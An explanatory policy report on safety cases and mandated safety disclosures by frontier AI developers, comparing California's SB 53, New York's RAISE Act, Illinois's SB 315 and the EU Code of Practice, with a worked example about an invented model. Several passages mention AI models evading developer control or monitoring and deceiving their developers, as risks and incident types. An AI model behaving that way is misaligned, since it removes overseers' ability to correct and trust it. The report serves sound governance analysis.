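# Safety cases and mandated safety disclosures by frontier AI developers: are they read, audited and acted on?

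## What safety cases and disclosed judgements are

A safety case is a document in which the organisation responsible for a system argues, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry began using safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and the method later spread to fields including carmaking, healthcare and high-rise buildings. Since about 2024, researchers, governments and AI companies have tried to apply it to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Several of these companies now publish documents explaining why they judge their models safe enough, and laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union require them to disclose parts of that reasoning.

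Such documents are self-disclosures, in which the company whose model might cause harm also reports how likely that harm is. Financial statements have the same weakness, since managers write the figures by which others will judge them, and accountants have worked on the problem for much longer. Accounting standards usefully distinguish the choices an author made from the things the author could not know.

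### The parts of a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough" in a given operating context, with four parts. The scope states which system the case covers, who can use it and how, and which later changes would require a new case. The objective defines "safe enough", for example as a maximum yearly probability of a given amount of harm. The arguments break that objective into smaller claims that, if all true, would establish that it is met. The evidence is the observable material that supports the claims, such as test results, expert surveys or records of procedure. Reviewers start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the developer has to persuade them otherwise.

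A safety case must explain why the developer's test results are good enough, not just report them. A safety framework is a company's standing rules for assessing and limiting severe risks across all its models. It might set a capability threshold above which a model needs extra safeguards. A safety case for a particular model would then have to show that the model falls below the threshold and defend the choice of threshold, since falling below a badly chosen one is weak evidence of safety.

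The word "argument" has two meanings in this literature. Buhl and colleagues use it for the whole hierarchy of claims. In the Claims-Arguments-Evidence notation, it means only the reason a particular piece of evidence supports a particular claim. This reason is easy to leave out. Feakins and colleagues point to a published template for a cyber safety case in which the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning in between. A reader can see the claim and the test score but has to guess why the developer thinks the score supports the claim.

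Their larger complaint is about timing. In the older industries, engineers begin the safety case at the design stage and revise it until the system is retired, so much of the evidence consists of design decisions. They argue that AI researchers mostly use safety cases to justify releasing a finished model in which the developer has failed to find a problem. The risk is what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made. Buhl and colleagues also recommend that developers start the safety case early and update it after release, so part of the dispute is about emphasis, but their main example is still the decision to deploy.

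### A small example

Suppose a developer wants to sell online access to a model, M. The misuse risk is that someone with no hacking experience uses M to shut down a hospital's computer network. The developer's safety case might run as follows (all figures are invented).

| Step | What the developer asserts | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | For a year after release, M will not enable an untrained person to shut down a hospital network | Judgement about which harm to rule out, and for how long |
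| Claim 1 | The hardest stage is spreading from one infected machine to the rest of the network, so a user whom M cannot help there will fail | Expert judgement, drawing on past attacks |
| Claim 2 | M completes that stage in 6 of 200 test runs, or 3% | Data |
| Claim 3 | The testers got as much out of M as a determined user would | Some data, mostly judgement |
| Claim 4 | New software tools will at most double M's success rate within the year, to 6% | Estimate from earlier models |
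| Claim 5 | A success rate below 10% is too low to make such attacks practical | Judgement |

The argument is that M succeeds 3% of the time, better tools might raise that to 6%, and 6% is below 10%, so the objective holds. Only one of the six rows contains a measurement, and even that measurement required someone to decide what the test networks should look like.

Even a more exact objective would require judgement. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case in which risk becomes unacceptable at a yearly probability of one in ten million of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. No feasible series of tests could observe a rate that low, so the developer would have to reason from test scores to the probability, and that reasoning would involve judgement.

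The case for M is an inability argument, Buhl and colleagues' term for arguing that a model cannot do enough damage even if somebody tries to make it. They expected early AI safety cases to take this form and to stop working as models improved. A developer must then argue that safeguards contain the model (control), that the model reliably avoids causing harm although it could (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have verified its safety (deference). In 2024 they found no well-established methods for supporting any of the three, so more of the case would rest on judgement than in the table above.

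### Judgements and sources of uncertainty in company accounts

International Accounting Standard 1 (IAS 1), which the IFRS Foundation publishes and companies in many countries follow, treats judgements and sources of estimation uncertainty as separate disclosures (paragraph 132). Under paragraph 122, a company must disclose the judgements, apart from those involving estimates, that its managers made in applying its accounting policies and that most affected the reported amounts. Under paragraph 125, it must disclose its assumptions about the future, and other major sources of estimation uncertainty, that carry a significant risk of a material adjustment to its assets or liabilities within the next financial year.

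These paragraph numbers will change when the IFRS Foundation's *IFRS 18 Presentation and Disclosure in Financial Statements* replaces IAS 1 for financial years that begin on or after 1 January 2027. Companies may adopt it earlier. The two rules move to *International Accounting Standard 8 Basis of Preparation of Financial Statements*, where paragraph 122 becomes 27G, paragraph 125 becomes 31A and paragraph 132 becomes 31H. Their substance is the same, and the only visible difference is that companies give their judgements alongside "material accounting policy information" where the 2021 edition of IAS 1 had "significant accounting policies".

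A manufacturer might sell stock to a bank and promise to buy it back six months later. Its managers must decide whether this was a sale, which adds to revenue, or in substance a loan secured on the stock, which does not. Both sides know all the facts, and the answer depends on how the managers interpret them. This is a judgement under paragraph 122. If a customer is also suing the manufacturer, and it has set aside £20 million for the outcome, that amount is a source of estimation uncertainty under paragraph 125, because nobody knows yet what the court will award. The managers will learn how far off the estimate was when the court rules.

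A single figure can contain both a judgement and an uncertainty. A company that owes pensions must convert payments due decades from now into a present value, using an interest rate taken from "high quality" corporate bonds. A payment of £100 million due in 20 years is worth about £46 million today at a rate of 4% and about £38 million at 5%. The rate is an assumption, and companies must show how sensitive the liability is to it. But the company must also decide which bonds count as high quality. In 2013 the IFRS Foundation's interpretations committee observed that this choice typically requires judgement and often has a significant effect on the accounts, and it placed the choice under paragraph 122. A reader who sees only the sensitivity analysis will miss the choice of bonds.

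A 2014 ruling by the same committee bears even more closely on safety. Managers must disclose any material uncertainty about whether their company can stay in business. The committee considered a company in trouble whose managers had weighed everything, including their rescue plans, and concluded that no such uncertainty remained, although reaching that conclusion had taken significant judgement. The committee decided that paragraph 122 still applied, so the managers had to disclose the judgements behind their conclusion. The AI counterpart is a developer that uses significant judgement to conclude that its model falls just short of a dangerous threshold.

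Applied to safety cases, the term "key judgement" means a choice by the author that the data did not dictate and that would change the conclusion if made differently. The 10% line in the case for M is an example. If the developer had drawn it at 5%, the same 200 test runs would have led to the opposite conclusion, and the runs give no reason to prefer either line. A source of uncertainty is an assumption or estimate that could turn out to be wrong and materially change the conclusion. One example is the claim that new tools will at most double M's success rate. If they quadruple it, the rate reaches 12% and the case fails. The measured 3% is also uncertain, because 6 successes in 200 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 1% to a little over 6%, and doubling the top of that range also crosses the 10% line.

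The two call for different scrutiny and different kinds of disclosure. A year after release, somebody can rerun the tests and see whether the success rate doubled. But no later measurement of M will show that 10% was the right limit, so a reviewer has to ask for the developer's reasons and consider whether other competent people would have chosen differently. For a source of uncertainty, the accounting standard suggests disclosing the nature of the assumption, the sensitivity of the result to it, the range of reasonably possible outcomes and any change since last year. The Financial Reporting Council, the UK's regulator of company reporting, says that better disclosures explain the specific judgements made, fit the company's own circumstances and put numbers on the uncertainties. By that standard, "we set the limit at 10%; at 5% the model would have failed" would be far more useful than "we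 consider the residual risk acceptable", which would tell a reviewer very little.

### Evaluation, external review, audit and acceptance

Testing, review and audit of an AI model differ in what the outside examiner looks at and in what others may conclude from the result, though people often use the three words loosely for any outside scrutiny.

An evaluation measures something about the model. The 200 test runs are an evaluation, and would still be one if an outside laboratory ran them. The result is evidence for the safety case, and the evaluator does not need to judge whether 10% is a sensible limit.

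In an external review, an outside body criticises the developer's argument, with or without access to unpublished evidence. A reviewer of the case for M might object that an untrained attacker could skip the supposedly hardest stage by buying stolen passwords. The reviewer can choose what to look at and need not reach an overall verdict. Buhl and colleagues suggest also having a third party write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous, so that a regulator does not read arguments only from the side that wants approval. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them.

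An audit is an independent examination against stated criteria that ends in a formal conclusion others may rely on. The criteria matter as much as the independence. If the criterion for M is "the developer followed its own safety framework", an auditor can confirm this without assessing whether the framework is any good. Expert reading by a public authority is not an audit. The FRC examines published company accounts for compliance with reporting rules, but it says that verifying the information is not its role and that it gives no assurance that the accounts are correct.

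Auditors also offer different levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, though not zero, and states the conclusion positively, as in "in our opinion, the developer's statement is fairly presented in all material respects." Ordinary audits of annual accounts use this level. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, mostly asking questions and checking whether the figures are consistent, and states the conclusion negatively, as in "nothing has come to our attention to suggest that the statement is materially wrong." For M, a limited engagement might consist of interviewing the testers and comparing their report with the published summary. A reasonable one would probably also require the auditor to inspect the raw logs and repeat some of the runs. The assurance level describes the auditor's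 confidence in the developer's statement, so "reasonable assurance" does not mean that the model is reasonably safe.

Regulatory acceptance is a decision with legal force. Buhl and colleagues describe how, in nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the safety case before it licenses the operator to build or run the facility. A regulator can accept a case without fully auditing it, and even a careful auditor may have no power to stop the activity.

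### From disclosure to action

Buhl and colleagues describe a three-step process: the developer produces the safety case, an internal or external reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker receives it. This fits an organisation that has already appointed a reviewer. Where a company only publishes a document or files it with an agency, there may be no reviewer, and it makes sense to count four stages. The developer states the judgement, someone able to assess it reads it, someone checks it against the evidence, and someone with power over the developer or the model acts on the result.

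The process can fail at any of these points. If the developer of M publishes the 3% but leaves out the 10% limit, no reader can question the limit. If the limit appears in the middle of a 200-page document, the people who read that far may know nothing about network attacks. A specialist who reads it may suspect that the testers gave up too early but be unable to check without the test logs. A specialist who gets the logs and proves that the testers did give up too early may have no way to reach anyone who can delay the release. Even if each of the four stages had an independent 70% chance of success, only about one flawed judgement in four would get a response.

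That arithmetic leaves out the possibility that disclosure can work even if nobody reads it. Buhl and colleagues argue that writing an argument out in full helps its writers find gaps in it, and a developer that expects a competent check may change its tests before anyone asks. Outsiders would have trouble seeing either effect, because both would happen inside the company.

The possible readers differ greatly in what they could do. A developer's own board can postpone a release, order more tests, replace the managers responsible and demand any internal document, but it depends on those managers for most of what it knows. Buhl and colleagues note that the more independent an internal reviewer is, the less time and hands-on knowledge of the models they tend to have. A regulator can demand information, impose penalties and, under some laws, refuse permission, but it needs staff who understand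 the subject, and AI companies pay such people well. Some regulators specifically examine judgements. ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, reports in *Judgements and estimates* (2022) that judgements and estimates continually topped the list of topics the FRC raised with companies when monitoring their accounts.

Investors and customers can put financial pressure on a developer. An investor can ask questions, vote against directors, demand a lower price or sell. A large customer, such as a hospital group that plans to build on M, can insist on contract terms, restrict how its staff use the model or buy from a competitor. Both have reason to care about a flawed judgement if they would bear the loss, but rather less if strangers would.

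Researchers and journalists can neither block a release nor withhold significant revenue. A researcher may be the reader best able to see that the 10% limit is arbitrary, and can try to reproduce the 3% result if the public version of M behaves like the version the developer tested. A journalist can compare this year's document with last year's, find former employees who remember how the limit was chosen, and report the matter to people who would never read a safety case. What they find has an effect only if a board, regulator, investor or customer acts on it.

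## What the laws require developers to disclose

California, New York and Illinois have passed nearly the same law. California's governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (DLA Piper, *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models*, 2025). New York rewrote its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act along the same lines in *S. 8828* (New York State Senate). Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). The law firm briefing *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) says the three laws share one core template, and long passages of the statutes are identical.

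The European Union's AI Act puts general duties on the makers of the most capable models. They can meet those duties by following a Code of Practice, but signing it is optional, and a company may show that it complies by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out what signatories must do about severe risks.

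These are the main terms. The EU entries on coverage, misleading answers and fines come from Articles 51 and 101 of the AI Act.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
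| Who is covered | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 training operations; most duties fall only on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California | Makers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations; the Code covers only its signatories |
| What they must state | Safety framework; transparency report; summaries of risk from internal use; critical incidents within 15 days | As in California, but incidents within 72 hours; also owners and contacts | As in New York, with some summaries in machine-readable form | Safety framework; Model Report justifying the remaining risk; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |
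| Who receives it | The public; the Office of Emergency Services for internal-use summaries and incidents | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | The public; the state emergency management agency; the Attorney General for incidents | The AI Office; the public gets summaries in some cases |
| What they may redact | Trade secrets, and whatever cybersecurity, public safety, national security or other laws require | As in California | As in California | From the AI Office's copy of the Model Report, only what national security law requires; more from public summaries |
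| What counts as a false statement | A materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, its management or compliance with the framework, unless made in good faith and reasonable | As in California | As in California | An incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a formal request for information |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | As in New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

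### Which companies and which risks

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that, under the New York law, a company that only builds products on somebody else's model is not a frontier developer.

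Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier developer that had, with its affiliates, more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic facts about each new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. They must also report critical safety incidents and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the main penalty clause in each of the three state laws covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller one that broke these rules would face no fine under that clause.

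The state laws define "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

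The hospital attack in the safety case for M, the invented model from the previous section, might not meet the definition. Hacking is not on the list of weapons, and a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". If a person directs the attack with M's help, the developer could argue that the scenario falls outside the definition, even if more than 50 patients might die. The developer could then leave the hospital assessment out of its public summaries.

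### California's framework and transparency report

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased models from theft and manages the risks of using its own models internally. The statute sets no thresholds, but a developer that breaks its own framework violates the law, which gives its voluntary promises legal force. If M's developer had promised not to release a model with a success rate above 10% and then released one at 12%, the Attorney General could sue, but the same release would not breach a framework that set the limit at 20%.

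The developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change. M's developer would therefore have to give public reasons for raising its limit from 10% to 15%, but it did not have to give any for initially choosing 10%. SB 53 otherwise requires a justification only when a developer redacts a published document, so a developer does not have to justify accepting a model's risk.

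The transparency report is due by the time a developer releases a new or substantially modified model. A large developer must use it to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put this information in a system card, the technical document that developers often publish with a new model. The statute encourages developers to disclose more but does not require it.

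A summary of an assessment can be very short. If M's developer does treat the hospital attack as a catastrophic risk, it could plausibly comply by writing that it tested M for cyber misuse under its framework, M stayed below the threshold, an outside laboratory ran some of the tests and a senior committee reviewed the results. A reader would not learn why the developer believed its testers had got as much out of M as a determined attacker would, or that it expected better tools to double M's success rate within a year. The framework has to describe how the developer defines thresholds, so it might include the 10% limit, but the developer need not give its reasons for that limit anywhere.

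SB 53 therefore requires less than a safety case. A developer must disclose its conclusion and outline the work behind it, but not the argument that connects them. The law also has no equivalent of the accounting rules on judgements and sources of uncertainty. A developer may choose to disclose its argument, judgements and sources of uncertainty, and may commit to doing so in its framework.

### Summaries of risk from internal use

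Companies often use a model internally before they sell it, and some models never go on sale. Internal use does not count as deployment under SB 53, so it triggers no transparency report. Instead, a large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster-response agency, "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. The summary is due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule, which does not need Cal OES's approval.

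The word "any" leaves a gap, because a developer that assessed little would have little to summarise. The framework has to describe how the developer assesses internal risks, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight, but the statute sets no minimum content or frequency for those assessments.

Cal OES must provide a confidential channel for the summaries and limit access to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are exempt from California's Public Records Act. Legislators justified the secrecy on the grounds that the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. It is reasonable to withhold some details for these reasons, such as how a model evaded a monitoring system, but the exemption also covers summaries that contain nothing sensitive.

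### Redactions, false statements and fines in California

SB 53 lets a developer redact published documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. The law does not require the developer to submit the original to the state routinely, so a reader who doubts that a redaction was necessary has only the developer's description to judge by.

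The ban on false statements covers what a developer says about catastrophic risk, how it manages that risk and, for large developers, whether it follows its own framework. The ban exempts statements that were both "made in good faith" and "reasonable under the circumstances", so an honest but careless claim could still be a violation.

If M's developer published 6 successes in 200 runs when its logs showed 26, that would be a false statement of fact, and the Attorney General could use the logs to prove it. If the developer instead published the correct figure and called the risk acceptable because 3% is below the 10% limit, the Attorney General would have to show that the claim was false or misleading, and then overcome the defence that an honest and reasonable person could have made the same claim. That defence looks strong where competent specialists disagree about the right limit. The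 ban therefore deters misreported data better than it deters poor judgement.

Proof that a developer has broken the law may have to come from its own employees. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents for telling the Attorney General, with reasonable cause, about a violation. Illinois gives similar protection, but the New York act has no such section.

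Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies. Several violations could add up to more, but one misleading risk summary would cost a large company little in fines, though bad publicity might cost it more.

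### Where New York and Illinois differ

New York requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how it handles the ten topics, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" them. Under the RAISE Act, developers report to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. A developer needs the office's agreement to report on internal use less often than every three months. The office can also make rules, and the act specifically allows it to consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so it could require fuller explanations without new legislation. SB 53 gives Cal OES, which receives California's reports, no comparable power. The only regulations it mentions for Cal OES would let developers meet their incident-reporting duties through an equivalent federal standard.

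New York also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement must list the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The office may ask for more information on the form, but the act does not make filing conditional on a finding that the model is safe. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

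Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the Illinois law's effective date as 1 January 2027, with some obligations phased in a year later. Under the act itself, only the duties to publish a framework and to hire an independent auditor start in 2028. The requirements for transparency reports and internal-use summaries, and the ban on false statements, take effect in January 2027. During the first year, developers must therefore summarise assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. Companies that already publish a framework for California should have no difficulty.

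Illinois requires the risk summaries in transparency reports to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would make it easier to compare many reports or spot a sentence that changed from one model to the next, but readers would still lack the reasoning and test logs that a short summary leaves out.

### The EU Model Report

Signatories to the EU Code must justify their decision to release a model. The chapter by Samwald and colleagues requires a company to first write a framework with its criteria for acceptable risk. For each severe risk, the company normally defines measurable tiers based on what models can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and it must explain how these tiers ensure that the risk is acceptable. It may go ahead with a model only if it finds the risks acceptable by its own criteria, after leaving a safety margin.

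The margin has to allow for the possibility that testers failed to draw out the model's full abilities, that the model may improve after the assessment, and that users may get around the safeguards. The first two are weak points in the case for M, and a signatory would need to show how the gap between 3% and 10% covered both.

The company then sends a Safety and Security Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The report has to contain:

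- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, including the safety margins
- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision
- its assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model
- all relevant test results, with an explanation of how the company ran and scored the tests
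- at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows

Besides reporting that M stayed below the threshold, M's developer would have to justify the threshold in its framework. The Model Report would also have to name developments that would undermine the conclusion, such as new tools that quadruple M's success rate. If one of these occurred, the developer would have to update the report. A company must also send an update at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

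A Model Report contains all four parts of a safety case in some form. The description of the model and its expected use gives the scope, the acceptance criteria give the objective, the justification contains the arguments, and the test results are the evidence. But the Code does not require the company to set out the argument claim by claim, so a reader may have to work out which test supports which conclusion. The company may also express its estimate of a risk as a single word, such as "moderate", and it chooses the criteria that its own model has to meet. A Model Report could be a good safety case, but a long document with a vague argument might also satisfy the Code.

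CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the chapter went "far beyond current industry practices" and would meaningfully improve safety if companies adopted it widely, but adoption is voluntary. Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

### Who has to read the filings

None of the four regimes requires a government to approve a developer's safety argument before release. The regimes differ in what officials must read and how they can respond.

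SB 53 requires Cal OES to review the critical safety incident reports that developers submit. For the internal-use summaries, the agency's only duties are to set up a channel for submitting them and to restrict access. It does not have to assess the summaries, ask questions about them or reply, even if a summary is weak. Developers publish their transparency reports on their own websites instead of sending them to the agency, and no official is required to read them. Cal OES may still read both the summaries and the transparency reports.

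Illinois likewise requires its emergency agency and Attorney General to review incident reports but not internal-use summaries. In New York, the office "shall consider" passing incident reports or internal-use summaries to the Attorney General where appropriate. It would almost certainly have to look at them to do this, so New York comes closest to requiring the office to read the summaries. However, the act does not require the office to test their claims or respond to the developer.

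The Code places duties on companies but none on the AI Office. The Model Report is due by the time the model goes on the market, which leaves no period for questions before release. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it first sends an interim version with the justification. If the Commission reads the report and objects, however, it has stronger powers than the states. Since 2 August 2026 its enforcement powers have included requesting information, obtaining access to models and ordering recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The AI Office can also ask for larger random samples from the tests and records of the key decisions behind the company's risk assessment.

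### What the public can see

Under the state laws, anyone can read a large developer's framework, its transparency reports and its stated reasons for redactions. New York and Illinois will also publish lists of the companies that have filed disclosure statements, and Illinois will publish redacted audit reports. Internal-use summaries and individual incident reports stay confidential. The public will see only anonymised incident totals in annual reports, the first of which is due from Cal OES to the legislature on 1 January 2027. New York and Illinois allow their annual reports to include other information relevant to the safety of frontier models, which could let officials describe general problems found in the internal-use summaries without naming a company.

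In the EU, the regulator receives far more than the public. The AI Office gets the full Model Report, but signatories have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce severe risks. The summary needs only high-level descriptions of the results and safeguards, and signatories can remove sensitive commercial information. They need not publish one for a model that qualifies as similarly safe to, or safer than, an earlier reference model.

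As a result, a European official could examine the reasoning behind M's release and ask for more, while a European researcher might see only a page or two. In California, an official and a researcher would start with the same public document. If that document left out the 10% limit, neither would know enough to question the limit.

### Choices still open

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written by a group led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy. In its account, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies have the power to verify their claims. This somewhat overstates the government's power under the statute. SB 53 allows the Attorney General to sue and requires Cal OES to review incident reports, but it does not give Cal OES the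 right to demand test logs or repeat an evaluation. The group does add that California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem". Since doing the work, one of the writers has joined Cal OES and another has joined Anthropic, a frontier developer.

Ziosi and colleagues write that California faces early choices about which companies the policy should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should triage information about incidents.

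The California Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. It has to consider whether outsiders could verify which developers are covered. That may be difficult, because a developer knows how much computing it used, while others often have to estimate. The legislature would have to change the law for any recommended update to take effect.

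The level of detail required in frameworks is harder to settle. SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", but it does not define how much a compliant framework must explain. The Attorney General could bring a case over a vague framework and let a court decide. New York's office could make a rule requiring more detail. A company that wrote a fuller framework for New York would probably publish the same one everywhere, so California might get more detailed disclosures too.

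SB 53 requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports but sets no deadline, order of priority or required response. A report that a model has deceived its developer to get around monitoring might need specialists' attention within hours, while another might only need to be counted in the annual totals. Cal OES also has to decide whether, after an incident, its staff should check the developer's earlier internal-use summaries to see whether the company had identified the risk and why it had considered it acceptable.

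## Four views of what mandated self-disclosure achieves

People disagree about what these laws achieve, even when they agree on what the laws require. Supporters think disclosure gives governments evidence they would otherwise lack and makes companies' promises enforceable in court. Sceptics think mandates mostly produce paperwork. Advocates of auditing would trust a disclosure only after an independent auditor had checked it, and advocates of licensing think a safety argument matters only if someone has the power to reject it. Several of the people and groups below hold more than one of these views.

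### Evidence and enforceable promises

Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned the work behind SB 53 in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter AI safety bill. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), starts from what an international scientific review had called the "evidence dilemma". A government that regulates early may choose useless measures, but if it waits for proof, the harm may already have happened. Expert opinion was little help in 2025, because some experts thought severe harm could come within months and others thought it was decades away.

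Requiring developers to publish what they know is useful whichever forecast is right. Developers know the most about their models and already produce much of the information for their own use, so publishing it should take little extra work. Officials can use the information when they buy AI systems, write rules and decide which companies to investigate. Bommasani and colleagues often prefer publication to confidential filing because journalists, academics and campaigners tend to notice harms before governments do.

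Their historical evidence comes mainly from tobacco and oil. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while they paid for campaigns to make the science look unsettled. Oil companies modelled global warming quite accurately between the 1960s and the 1980s but told the public that it was uncertain. On this account, earlier disclosure would have let governments respond sooner and spared the companies much litigation. The American tobacco settlement of 1998 alone committed companies to pay at least $200 billion over 25 years. Bommasani and colleagues say they do not attribute the same motives to AI companies.

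In both industries the companies were hiding findings, a problem that a disclosure law handles well. Such a law is less useful for the 10% limit in the safety case for M, the invented model, because the company has no record of the limit's true value. Disclosure helps there only if the law also obtains the developer's reasons, and American constitutional law may make reasons harder to obtain than facts. Bommasani and colleagues note that courts are more likely to uphold a compelled disclosure if it is "purely factual and uncontroversial" than if it is "highly subjective". Many key judgements in a safety case are closer to subjective, so the most important part of the case may be the hardest to require by law.

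Supporters of SB 53 also argue that it would hold companies to promises they had already made. Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all voluntarily committed to test their models and adopt safety protocols. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* that it would codify these commitments and "establish a level playing field". Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, described it similarly. A company that spends months keeping a voluntary promise can lose customers to a rival that quietly drops the same promise, but the rival risks a lawsuit once the promise has legal force. Bommasani and colleagues hope for a "race to the top", in which companies adopt better practices because outsiders would notice if they did not, but the researchers expect this only where someone verifies the disclosures.

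Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 on the same grounds and call it a "critical first step". Their agreement with the California report is weaker support because the two works share writers. Scott Singer was a lead writer of both, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California report, also helped write the later one. OpenAI, which had raised concerns about the bill, has since called the law an "important foundation". In August 2026, it asked California to add a duty to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

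The main difficulty for this view is that developers write the promises they must later keep. M's developer could choose a lenient limit, describe it in terms too vague to break, or weaken it later. Bommasani and colleagues address the related charge of "transparency washing", which means pursuing disclosure without real change. They argue that public documents let governments, the press and researchers hold companies to account together, and that a concrete plan for analysing disclosures and acting on them would help. SB 53 contains no such plan for transparency reports. In February 2026, about a month after the law took effect, Wiener said it was too soon to judge its effectiveness, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026).

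### Mandates that mostly produce paper

Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, law professors at the universities of Chicago and Michigan, think mandated disclosure has failed in nearly every field where legislators have tried it. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), they blame the politics that produce the mandates, the incentives of those who must disclose and, most of all, readers' limited ability to use what they receive. In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), a summary of their book of the same name, Ben-Shahar writes that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

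Ben-Shahar and Schneider write about consumer protection, where one party to a transaction has to inform the other. Whalen, in *Professor's book examines mandated disclosure*, gives the example of an iTunes customer who faces 15,000 words before a 99-cent download. Ben-Shahar and Schneider do not discuss AI developers, so anyone who applies their argument to SB 53 has to show that it still holds.

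The political part of the argument applies fairly well to frontier AI. A legislature can pass a disclosure law without deciding how safe a product has to be, and companies usually object to disclosure less than they would to a safety standard. SB 1047 provided for third-party audits, and Newsom vetoed it after objections from the technology industry. He later signed SB 53, which left out the audits.

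Developers' incentives also fit the argument. SB 53 bans false statements but does little about vague ones, so a lawyer for M's developer has a reason to replace "users are unlikely to get more out of M than our testers did" with "we tested M extensively in line with our framework". The new sentence is so vague that a court could hardly find it false.

Schneider and Ben-Shahar's argument about readers, which they consider the most important, applies less well to AI disclosure. Shoppers generally have to read the terms themselves to benefit from them, but a safety framework can be useful if ten specialists read it and warn everyone else. The best answer from sceptics of AI disclosure is probably that even a specialist can do little with a summary that leaves out the reasoning and the test logs.

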